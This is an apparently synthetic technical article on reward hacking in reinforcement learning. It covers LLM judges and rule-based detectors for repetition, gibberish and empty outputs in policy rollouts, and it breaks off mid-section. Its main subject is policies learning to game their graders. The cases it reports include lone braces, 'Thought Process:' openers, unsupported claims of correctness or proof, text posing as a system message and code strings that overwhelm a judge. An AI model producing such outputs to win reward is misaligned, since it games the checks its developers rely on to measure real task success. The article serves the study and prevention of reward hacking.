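# LLM judges that flag repetition, gibberish and irrelevant text in reinforcement-learning rollouts

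## Degenerate output and the training loop in which it appears

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and one complete output, including its reasoning and any calls to outside tools, a rollout. Some rollouts break down and repeat the same text, turn to gibberish or stop after a word. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output, can flag these rollouts so that they get no reward or are left out of training.

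Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast the outcomes of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On a question about how far the American football player Patrick Mahomes would run with the ball in the Super Bowl, the trained model began "Alright, so I need to Patrick Mahomes" and continued in Chinese with scraps of English. Other answers lost the middles of words and sentences, as in "Lamar Jac. . . that". The reward was the negative squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so a half-Chinese answer received the same reward as a lucid one with the same probability. A filter has to catch such answers, however good the forecast, and either cut their reward or keep them out of the update. In later runs, Turtel and colleagues added such a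 filter, a scorer that deducted reward for stray foreign text, random strings and missing explanations.

### The training loop

The forecasting model learned under a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a prompt, for instance a maths problem, from the training set.
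2. The policy writes a group of rollouts for that one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, Turtel and colleagues four.
3. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. It may be a rule that compares the final answer with a stored one, a formula like the one above, a trained reward model or an LLM judge.
4. The trainer converts the rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is its distance above or below the average of its group.
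5. The trainer changes the policy's weights so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less so. The changed policy then writes the next group.

For a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / s, where s = √( Σ (rⱼ − mean)² / (n − 1) ).

Throughout, s is the sample standard deviation, with n − 1 in the denominator. Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, part of a Hugging Face course, works through a group of eight answers to 2 + 2 × 6. The four right answers earn a reward of 1 and the four wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.5 and s is 0.53, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.94 and each wrong one −0.94. Turtel and colleagues divide by n instead of n − 1, which would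 give advantages of ±1.00 here. The choice of denominator changes the size of the update but not its direction.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the scorer mistakenly accepts gibberish as one of the four rewarded answers, each token in it receives an advantage of +0.94, the same as each token in a correct derivation.

Advantages are also relative to the group. If all eight rollouts are nonsense and earn 0, the mean and s are both 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes such a group as having no contrast between right and wrong. In practice, the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so every advantage is zero and the policy gets no push away from the nonsense.

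The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also included a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which favours ordinary prose even when all advantages are zero. Hugging Face's public training library sets the penalty's weight to zero by default, and its *GRPO Trainer* documentation cites several studies that found the penalty inessential. With that setting, the objective favours readable text only if the reward does.

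### Kinds of broken text

Degenerate output is text that no longer conveys content. Content redundancy and padding are different faults, because the text remains readable. The invented answers below all respond to the prompt "A ticket costs 14 euros. What do three tickets cost?"

| Kind | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | The same words, sentences or steps again and again, without progress | "I multiply 14 by 3. I multiply 14 by 3. I multiply 14 by 3. I multiply…" |
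| Gibberish | Strings or word sequences with no meaning | "Three tick of 42ing }} wherefore euros the 3 3 lo" |
| Empty or near-empty answer | Nothing, or too little to be an answer | "The" |
| Text off the question | Readable text unrelated to the task | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." |
| Content redundancy | Readable text that restates what the answer has already said | "Three tickets cost 42 euros. In other words, the total for three is 42 euros." |
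| Padding | Added text that does not help to answer the question | "Planning a trip is exciting, and budgets matter. Three tickets cost 42 euros." |

The last two answers are correct, and a reader might not mind them, but even readable text can be a product of reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts verbosity in the most common class of such hacks, in which a model learns to produce surface features that go along with high scores because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

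Repetition is not always a fault either. A brute-force search that checks N = 41, then N = 42, then N = 43 reuses one template but does new work each time, and a user may ask for the same line ten times. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) excludes both cases from its definition of a loop. That definition is also narrower than the one in the table, because a loop must continue until the token budget runs out. An answer that repeats itself fifty times and then stops counts as healthy. Even so, the paper reports loops in 3.2% to 8.6% of the responses that three open models with seven or eight billion parameters gave to test prompts from the same sources as the training prompts. The share was about 1% or less on programming and medical questions from two other sources.

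*ROSS*, a 2026 paper on repairing models after reinforcement learning, describes a case that is hard to place in these categories. After training on mathematics, a four-billion-parameter model would derive an answer correctly, print it in a box, and then keep printing boxed answers. Of its responses, 84.5% held at least five boxed-answer markers, the mean was 628 markers per response, and the median response reached the 16,384-token limit. The tail is a loop because it makes no progress, but it is also redundancy because each line is a readable restatement. Plain GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout, so a penalty for the tail also penalizes the correct derivation.

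Language models fell into repetitive loops before they were trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue passages of web text by always choosing the most probable next token. Of the continuations, 73.66% ended in repetition, compared with 0.28% of human-written text. Each time a phrase recurred, the model became more likely to repeat it. Sampling tokens from the model's full distribution removed the loops but produced incoherent text. Both faults appeared without reinforcement learning, so a policy may already have them when that training starts, and the updates can make them rarer or more frequent.

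### Nonsense that earns nothing and nonsense that earns reward

Sometimes training becomes unstable and the policy drifts into text that no scorer rewards. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this in search agents, models that answer a question by sending queries to a search engine over several turns. The reward was the word overlap between the agent's answer and the true one, or 0 if the output lacked the required format. Garbled output could therefore earn little reward, but past a certain point in training the agents wrote mixtures of letters and Unicode symbols, and later repeated a few tokens over and over.

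Wu and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the updates. When most answers are wrong, training keeps pushing the policy away from rollouts that are well-formed English but end in a wrong answer. There are too few positive advantages to keep the policy producing coherent language, so its distribution over tokens flattens and gibberish becomes more probable. Advantages sum to zero across the rollouts of one group, so the imbalance presumably arises at the token level, where a long failed rollout applies its negative advantage to more tokens than a short successful rollout does its positive one. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the curves, in which negative advantages dominate for almost the whole run. Their remedy, which rescales the positive advantages to match the negative ones, avoided collapse in all three models they trained. They combined it with two other changes,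 so that result alone does not show which change prevented the collapse.

Training can also become unstable for other reasons. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, reports that adding a term to the objective to reward diversity could lead to garbled output and then collapse, so the developers removed it. Hugging Face points to a mismatch between the fast engine that generates the rollouts and the engine that computes the updates. The two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, which biases the gradient and can destabilise training.

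In other runs, the policy happens to produce a meaningless string that the scorer accepts. The string receives a positive advantage, so the policy produces it more often. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports such strings, including a lone "{" that was accepted by a model trained to check maths answers. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, unlike an agent's decline into garbage that earns no reward.

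The answers mixing Chinese and English in Turtel and colleagues' paper fall between these cases. The reward neither encouraged nor penalized mixing the languages, so the model could drift into it as long as the answer ended with a readable number.

The reward curve is the quickest way to tell the causes apart. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed training runs, gives separate first checks for a reward stuck at zero and for a reward that rises while held-out test performance falls. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy dropped.

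When nonsense earns reward, the filter should remove that reward. In the group of eight above, cutting the accepted gibberish from 1 to 0 moves its advantage from +0.94 to −0.72, so the policy learns to avoid it. When nonsense already earns 0, the filter can only keep the rollout from doing damage in the update. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that very long, repetitive responses produced large gradients that threatened the model's stability. Its training stopped generation once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, rather than penalising the repetition afterwards. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses a milder method for rollouts that run out of tokens or turns. They stay in the group average, so they still affect the other rollouts' advantages, but they contribute no gradient of their own.

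There is little evidence that removing degenerate rollouts cures instability. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes a method called SimpleTIR that discards any rollout containing a "void turn", a turn that is fragmented, repetitive or ends too soon. When Wu and colleagues compared SimpleTIR with a standard GRPO baseline, it delayed collapse only slightly, from 28% to 32% of the way through the run for one model, from 71% to 76% for a second and from 20% to 26% for a third. Removal can also make the problem worse. In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), the share of over-long rollouts went up when they were left out of training. Many of these were repetitive, and *rStar2-Agent* suggests that, without a negative signal, nothing discouraged the policy from producing them. Filtering may prevent some bad updates, but if the updates themselves are unbalanced, the fix has to be made to the updates.

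### Two jobs for a judge

An LLM judge can have two roles in this loop. A scoring judge assesses whether an answer is correct or good, and its verdict is the main reward. A degeneration judge checks only whether the output is broken, redundant or irrelevant to the question, regardless of correctness. The same model could do both jobs with different prompts. A degeneration judge should pass a fluent wrong answer, which a scoring judge should fail, and should flag the boxed-answer loop from *ROSS*, which a scoring judge should pass.

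*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives a small example of why a training run might need both. Its developers trained an agent using the benchmark's own checker, which relies partly on an LLM judge, as the reward. The agent learned to fill its actions with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to approve them. The developers then added a "style" check that was the same for every task, and in follow-up experiments it stopped the exploit. The style check could reject the code strings without having to decide, as the original judge did, whether an action met the requirements of the task.

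The two roles also fail in different ways. A scoring judge can wrongly accept a meaningless answer, which rewards the policy for nonsense. Papers usually report how often this happens as a false-positive rate. A degeneration judge can miss a broken output or wrongly flag a sound one, such as a long but legitimate list. A scoring judge's false positive is therefore nonsense that it accepted, while a degeneration judge's is a sound output that it flagged.

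## How meaningless text comes to earn reward

In mathematics, a program that compares the policy's final answer with a stored reference almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it sometimes rejects a correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* puts the average recall of such programs at 86%, so they reject about one correct answer in seven. For instance, a program may reject 45° when the reference is π/4. Developers have added language models to the reward because these judges can recognise that the two are the same angle, but some of them also approve empty answers.

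### Why a judge approves an answer with no content

The judge receives the reference answer, the policy's answer and usually the question, and decides whether the two answers match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* shows two failures of one such judge. In the first, the question was a sum with the reference answer 0.3, and the policy submitted a single symbol. The judge described the symbol as a set containing 0.3 and approved it on the grounds that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. The submission contained no number, so the judge presumably took 0.3 from the reference answer. In the second, the policy submitted a long run of random characters. The judge began copying them into its reasoning, broke off, and declared the answers equivalent without comparing them.

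Larger judges may also err by solving the question themselves. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a large judge tends to do this and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of the policy's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet do so. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, had accepted meaningless answers to grade-school maths problems 87.6% of the time, and without the question it accepted none. On a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Self-solving therefore can't be the whole explanation. Removing the question also isn't always an option, because a judge often needs it to grade open-ended answers.

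The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used two versions. One left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The other included the question but not that instruction, and was used with the judge whose flaws the policy later exploited. Even with the instruction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, accepted lone symbols 44.4% of the time.

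### A more accurate judge that made training worse

*From Accuracy to Robustness* first tested a hybrid scorer, in which a rule-based program checked each answer and a language model judged only those the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, the trained policy averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for a policy trained with the rules alone. The judge added 25.7% to the training time.

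The researchers then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgements, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the answers that the rules had rejected, the judge's precision (the share of its approvals that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers that it approved) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

The judge did worse in training. At around iteration 450, the reward rose sharply. To check whether the policy had improved, the researchers had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's scores did not rise with the reward, and they fell steeply towards the end of the run. Most of the answers the judge wrongly accepted were single symbols or gibberish. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6 on the benchmarks, and accuracy later collapsed. The damage was clearer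 on other data. On a second maths set, the policy reached 55.5, compared with 58.7 when rules alone supplied the reward. After training on general science questions, it scored 35.9 on a science benchmark, slightly below the 36.4 it had scored before any training.

To measure the flaw directly, the researchers then wrote 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer to 471 problems and counted how often each judge approved them. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% on average, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning, even though its accuracy had also risen. A rate of 12.3% is hardly safe either, yet no policy exploited the untuned judge in their runs. How often a judge accepts a fixed set of bad answers evidently isn't enough to predict what will happen in training.

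One judge, xVerify, did well on both counts. It is a discriminative verifier, which here means that it returns a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. The three-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4% of the meaningless answers. When it served as the model half of the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for the whole run, and accuracy on a competition benchmark was still rising at step 550. This was a single run, but it continued well past the point at which the fine-tuned judge had failed.

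*From Accuracy to Robustness* offers two reasons for the difference. A judge that writes out its reasoning produces more text that a misleading answer can disrupt, and training on right-or-wrong labels teaches a model to ignore surface features. The second reason looks stronger, because many general-purpose judges were still easy to fool when Zhao and colleagues asked them for only a yes or no.

### How many judges have the flaw

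Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their own training runs collapsed. They were training a seven-billion-parameter policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and response length fell below 30 tokens. When they tested the finished policy on 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its outputs consisted only of the phrase "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the outputs correct.

They then submitted ten answers without content, either punctuation or stock opening phrases, to a range of judges on five question sets. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them and Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6%. The proprietary models did better, with GPT-4o accepting 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. But some strings had much higher acceptance rates than these averages, and a policy needs only one string that works. For the worst combination of string and question set, GPT-4o accepted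 53.6% and Claude 57.7%. GPT-4o is therefore an imperfect referee too. It could expose the policy in the earlier experiment because it did not share the weakness that the policy had found.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the same Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of meaningless answers. That test used different strings and questions, and its prompt left out the question and included a warning about nonsense. The prompt probably explains much of the gap, given what happened when Zhao and colleagues removed the question.

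Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably fix the problem. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average fell to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically announces a plan without solving anything. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 existing graded answers. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter judge accepted 12.6% of meaningless answers on average and 31.0% in the worst case. Training on the graded answers alone cut these rates to 1.1% and 11.5%. Adding the fragments cut them to 0.1% and 2.9%, and agreement with human graders was about the same. Ordinary training therefore accounts for most of the fall in the average, and the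 fragments mainly helped with the worst case.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, that this retrained judge has only been tested offline. They also describe an experiment in which Li, Wu and Liu tested a repaired judge during reinforcement learning. With the original judge, which gave a yes-or-no verdict, 5 of 10 runs on a maths dataset collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which the policy locked into within about 170 steps. Empty outputs made up 88% of the wrongful acceptances. Fine-tuning the judge on strings known to fool it prevented all eight such collapses across two datasets, but a fresh search found new strings that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

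### Which flaw a policy finds

A judge's random errors mostly slow training down, because the policy can't learn from them, but if the judge errs whenever some feature is present, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separated the two cases by planting errors in a perfect checker for arithmetic. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and still did the sum, and its accuracy stalled. When the word was "python", the policy began writing Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. Egashira and colleagues also found that training can collapse even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start. The outcome depends on how often the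 policy already produces the feature, and how much better outputs with the feature score than outputs without it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a forecast for real LLM judges. A policy can only be rewarded for a string that it actually writes and that the judge actually accepts. They therefore multiply the two rates and call the product exposure:

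exposure = N × (share of the policy's answers that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

N is the number of rollouts per training step, 256 in their runs, so exposure is the number of rewarded junk answers to expect in one step. Both rates can be measured before training. They sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy to measure how often it produces junk. To measure how often the judge rewards junk, they submitted one fixed string per pattern on 471 problems, except for gibberish, where they used new random characters each time.

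The study covered 14 patterns, including lone symbols, gibberish, bare opening phrases and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, hardly ever wrote any of these. So before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. The same string, with the same acceptance rate, could therefore be common in one run and rare in another.

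The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges. In 24 of the runs, each of four judges was used to train all three versions of the policy, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. The other three judges added nine runs on hard problems, and the last three runs were controls without planted junk. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked whether answers were correct, and a pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong answers that contained it and were accepted by the judge had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

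The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts a pattern multiplied by how often the policy already produces it. The pattern with the highest wrongful acceptance rate spread first in 6 of these runs, and the pattern the policy already produced most often spread first in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern to spread ranked highest on neither measure alone.

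A smaller set of runs, with just two planted patterns each, shows how this works. The judge in both runs below was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Run | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Appeal to authority ("my analysis shows this is correct") | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited from step 60 |
| A | Claim of a proof that never comes | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
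| B | Claim of a proof that never comes | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited from step 60 |
| B | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

Claiming to have a proof fooled the judge 90% of the time in both runs, but this tactic lost in run A because the policy rarely used it. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome of all six runs of this kind.

Exposure also explains why policies in *From Accuracy to Robustness* exploited the fine-tuned judge but not its less accurate parent. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and its parent on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the parent in one, the only run in which the parent's highest exposure passed 1.92. No pattern with exposure below that level spread in any of the main runs.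 That threshold comes from runs of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each, and there is no reason to expect the same one elsewhere. The general finding does apply more widely, as Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, conclude from a quite different task that policies exploit a checker's leniency about behaviour within their reach.

The forecast has two limits. Exposure is only slightly better than wrongful acceptance alone at predicting whether a pattern will take off at all, as opposed to which will take off first. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for wrongful acceptance. Exposure also describes the starting policy, so it is little help in predicting later stages. In six runs a second pattern took off after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more readily.

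### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No run on easy problems, solved five to seven times in eight, was exploited, even at exposures as high as 9.4. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the junk answers on both kinds of problem. The outcomes differed because of how GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

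Take a group of eight rollouts in which the judge accepts k and rejects the rest. With q = k/8, the mean reward is q and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer lies 1 − q above the mean, so its advantage is

A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, q is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer lies 0.875/0.354 = 2.47 standard deviations above the mean. If it accepts seven, the standard deviation is the same, but each accepted answer lies only 0.125 above the mean, or 0.35 standard deviations.

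| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

A lone brace thus gets seven times the advantage when it is the only accepted answer in its group as when it is accepted alongside six solutions. Lyu and colleagues found that early in training the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. At those rates, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one, a ratio of about 2.6. Some GRPO variants narrow this gap by not dividing by the standard deviation, but an accepted answer on a hard problem would still count about twice as much as one on an easy problem.

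The size of the push is only part of it, because the judge does not accept a junk string every time. When it refuses, the string gets a negative advantage, and on easy problems that penalty is large. What counts is the average over both outcomes, which is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where f is the rate at which the judge accepts the string. The appeal to authority in run A had f = 0.61. On hard problems, with q at about 0.21, the average comes to roughly +0.98. On easy problems, with q at about 0.64, it is about −0.06. The policy does slightly better there by solving the problem, and training makes the string rarer.

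One failed prediction supports this reading. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one pattern and predicted which of the others would come first. They were right in three runs. In the fourth, their prediction based on exposure was a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for all answers. That pattern never became more common, and a different one came first. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which might have confounded the comparison, but the gap in acceptance rates also appeared among problems from a single source.

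### Training without planted junk

In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with junk because their policy produced almost none on its own. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers fit any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would start at an exposure below 0.03, about 70 times below the lowest level at which a pattern spread. The three control runs without this junk used the most vulnerable judge and the hard problems, and the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The main runs therefore show which flaw a policy exploits first once it writes junk, but not how often that happens in ordinary training. It may well be rare for a small policy and a short run.

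Yet the collapses that *From Accuracy to Robustness* and Zhao and colleagues report happened without any planting. Scale may be one reason. The run in *From Accuracy to Robustness* generated 8,192 rollouts per iteration, or about 3.7 million by the time the reward jumped. A whole run by Lyu and colleagues generated 76,800. If one answer in roughly 9,000 were junk, the larger run would produce about one per iteration. This explanation is only a guess, because each junk answer would also carry less weight in so large a batch. Neither *From Accuracy to Robustness* nor Zhao and colleagues report how often the starting policy wrote the string that later earned the reward.

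Meaningless text may also enter through the fine-tuning data. In the two-pattern runs, junk made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the policy exploited it in every run. A dataset could plausibly contain a few per cent of truncated or empty answers, particularly if another model wrote it and nobody filtered it.

Newer judges have fewer of these flaws. Lyu and colleagues also audited two open models from 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the other strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5% of problems, so the team did not train against it.

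### What a degeneration judge could have stopped

None of these experiments included a degeneration judge, so we can only infer its effect. The most common cases are also the easiest to judge, because lone symbols, gibberish, empty outputs and an opening phrase with nothing after it are recognisably broken without a reference answer. A degeneration judge doesn't need to see the reference, so it could not mistakenly read 0.3 into a bare symbol.

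Suppose the scoring judge accepts one correct answer and one string of gibberish in a group on a hard problem. Without a check for gibberish, each has an advantage of +1.62. If a flag cuts the gibberish's reward to zero, the correct answer's advantage rises to +2.47 and the gibberish's falls to −0.35. If the gibberish was the only accepted answer, the flag leaves every answer with the same reward, and only an added penalty could discourage the gibberish. At the hard problems' average accuracy of 16.6%, roughly a quarter of groups would contain no correct answer.

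For the same reason, the check has to be in place early. Once a policy writes its opening phrase in 94% of outputs, many groups contain only outputs with that phrase, and the run would probably have to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

Fluent but meaningless text is harder to detect. "My analysis shows this is correct" is grammatical and on topic, so a judge that checks only for loops and gibberish would let it through. Its prompt would have to include a check for whether the output contains an answer at all. Such gaps matter because a policy switches to another pattern when one is blocked. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of their runs, the policy exploited a different one, only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

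A judge that flags repetition, gibberish and irrelevant text cannot catch the fake Python programs from the arithmetic experiment. They were readable and on topic, and each ended in a number, so only a scorer that checks the number could have withheld the reward.

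## Tests without a judge, and what they leave undetected

A short program can catch many broken outputs without calling a second language model. It can find empty answers by counting words, and loops by comparing the end of a rollout with the text just before it. These tests take very little compute and always give the same result for the same text. But they mostly measure form, so they can miss a well-formed answer that has no content.

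### Repeated phrases

The simplest test counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens:

Repetition-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

The loop "I multiply 14 by 3. I multiply 14 by 3. I multiply 14 by 3." has 15 words and so 14 overlapping pairs, but only five different ones: "I multiply", "multiply 14", "14 by", "by 3" and, across the full stop, "3 I". Its Repetition-2 is 1 − 5/14 = 0.64. The table compares it with two other invented texts, ignoring punctuation.

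| Text | Different pairs / all pairs | Repetition-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The loop above | 5 / 14 | 0.64 |
| "Three tickets cost 42 euros. In other words, the total for three is 42 euros." | 13 / 14 | 0.07 |
| "If n is 1, the claim holds. If n is 2, the claim holds." and so on up to 10 | 25 / 69 | 0.64 |

The second text is redundant, but it scores close to zero because it restates the answer in other words. The third text checks a new case in each sentence, yet it scores the same as the loop. Longer n-grams separate the third text from the loop better. Repetition-4 is 0.58 for the loop and 0.36 for the ten cases, because a four-word run is more likely than a shorter one to contain the number that changes.

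Long texts also score higher than short ones, since any long text reuses common phrases. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, allow for this in a penalty for stories. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to write fiction, with a larger language model as the scoring judge. A program computes ρ₄, the share of repeated 4-grams in the whole story, ρ_loc, the same share within a sliding window of 64, and ρ_line, the share of duplicate lines. The penalty is

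r = min(1.5, 0.8 × (0.7 × max(0, ρ₄ − 0.08) + 0.3 × ρ_loc) + 0.4 × ρ_line).

The program does not penalize the first 8% of repeated 4-grams. It subtracts a multiple of r from the reward and multiplies the judge's score by 1 − r/0.8, or by zero once r reaches 0.8. If a story is one phrase repeated over and over on a single line, ρ₄ and ρ_loc are close to 1 and ρ_line is 0, so r is about 0.76 and the story keeps 6% of the judge's score. With a line break after each phrase, r rises to about 1.16 and the story keeps none of the judge's score. A separate rule removes the judge's score from any story under 150 words.

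Refrains are also penalized. If repeats of a refrain make up a tenth of a story's lines, the line term alone sets r to 0.04 and lowers the judge's score by 5%.

N-gram counts are also useful for monitoring a training run. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a maths model with several reward models that score each reasoning step. With two of them, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and an n-gram repetition score came close to its maximum of 1. The score needs no reference answers, so plotting it during training could have exposed the problem.

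### Loops at the end of a rollout

If a rollout reasons well for 10,000 tokens and then loops for 500, a count over the whole text will barely change. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ShortOPD*, therefore test only the last 512 tokens. For each possible cycle length p from 1 to 10, their program compares every token with the one p places earlier. In "yes no yes no yes", every such comparison matches for p = 2, even though the text stops in the middle of a cycle. The program then applies three rules:

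1. At least 90% of the last 32 comparisons must match. A rollout that loops and then recovers therefore passes.
2. The program extends the loop backwards for as long as at least 90% of the comparisons match.
3. It flags the rollout if the loop has at least three cycles and 128 tokens. In short rollouts, 64 tokens are enough if they make up 30% of the text.

A loop with a longer cycle, such as a repeated paragraph, gets past this test.

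*ShortOPD* uses the detector to set the maximum length of later rollouts and does not change the reward. The researchers had removed a quarter of a model's parameters and were retraining it to match the original model's token probabilities. Early in training, 55% to 75% of rollouts ended in loops. By shortening rollouts while loops were common, they came within two points of the score they got with a fixed limit of 8,192 tokens, and training took 8.5 hours instead of 35.9. Some of the time saved must come from the method's lower limit of 2,048 tokens.

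Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, combine three kinds of repetition in one penalty. They used it while training models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish. The penalty covers:

- **Consecutive loops:** the same run of one to five tokens, repeated back to back.
- **Token flooding:** any single token that makes up more than 15% of the output, with a penalty that grows quadratically.
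- **Repeated characters:** four or more identical characters in a row.

The program divides the total by the square root of the output's length and caps the result at 1. The token flooding check catches a word that recurs with other words in between, which a search for back-to-back repeats would miss. The character rule, however, also applies to the number 10000 and the row of dashes under a table's header.

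Gurgurov and colleagues also used compressibility, but only to clean their training data. The compression program zlib replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so loops shrink far more than ordinary prose, which shrinks by a factor of perhaps two or three. The team discarded any text of at least 200 tokens that shrank by a factor of 18 or more. This test doesn't depend on a particular cycle length, so it can catch the repeated paragraph that the *ShortOPD* detector misses.

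Loops that vary slightly from one cycle to the next are harder to find. *EMO* (Xia, Tang and Deng, 2026) describes a detector for them, written after Meta's open Llama models sometimes filled their whole token budget with short cycles. Once an answer passes 4,000 tokens, the program measures the rate of novel tokens in each of the last three 200-token windows, relative to a 400-token baseline window. If all three rates are below 0.10, it stops generation. On a calibration set, the detector caught 97% of degenerate answers and raised no false alarms. It also made a maths benchmark run about 12 times faster.

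This is a good result, but the test covered only Llama models answering benchmark questions, with no training involved, and researchers normally use a calibration set to choose their thresholds. Even on fresh data, zero false alarms in 100 sound answers would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A long table of numbers would be a harder test, because few new tokens may appear after the first 4,000.

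### Token probabilities

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ).

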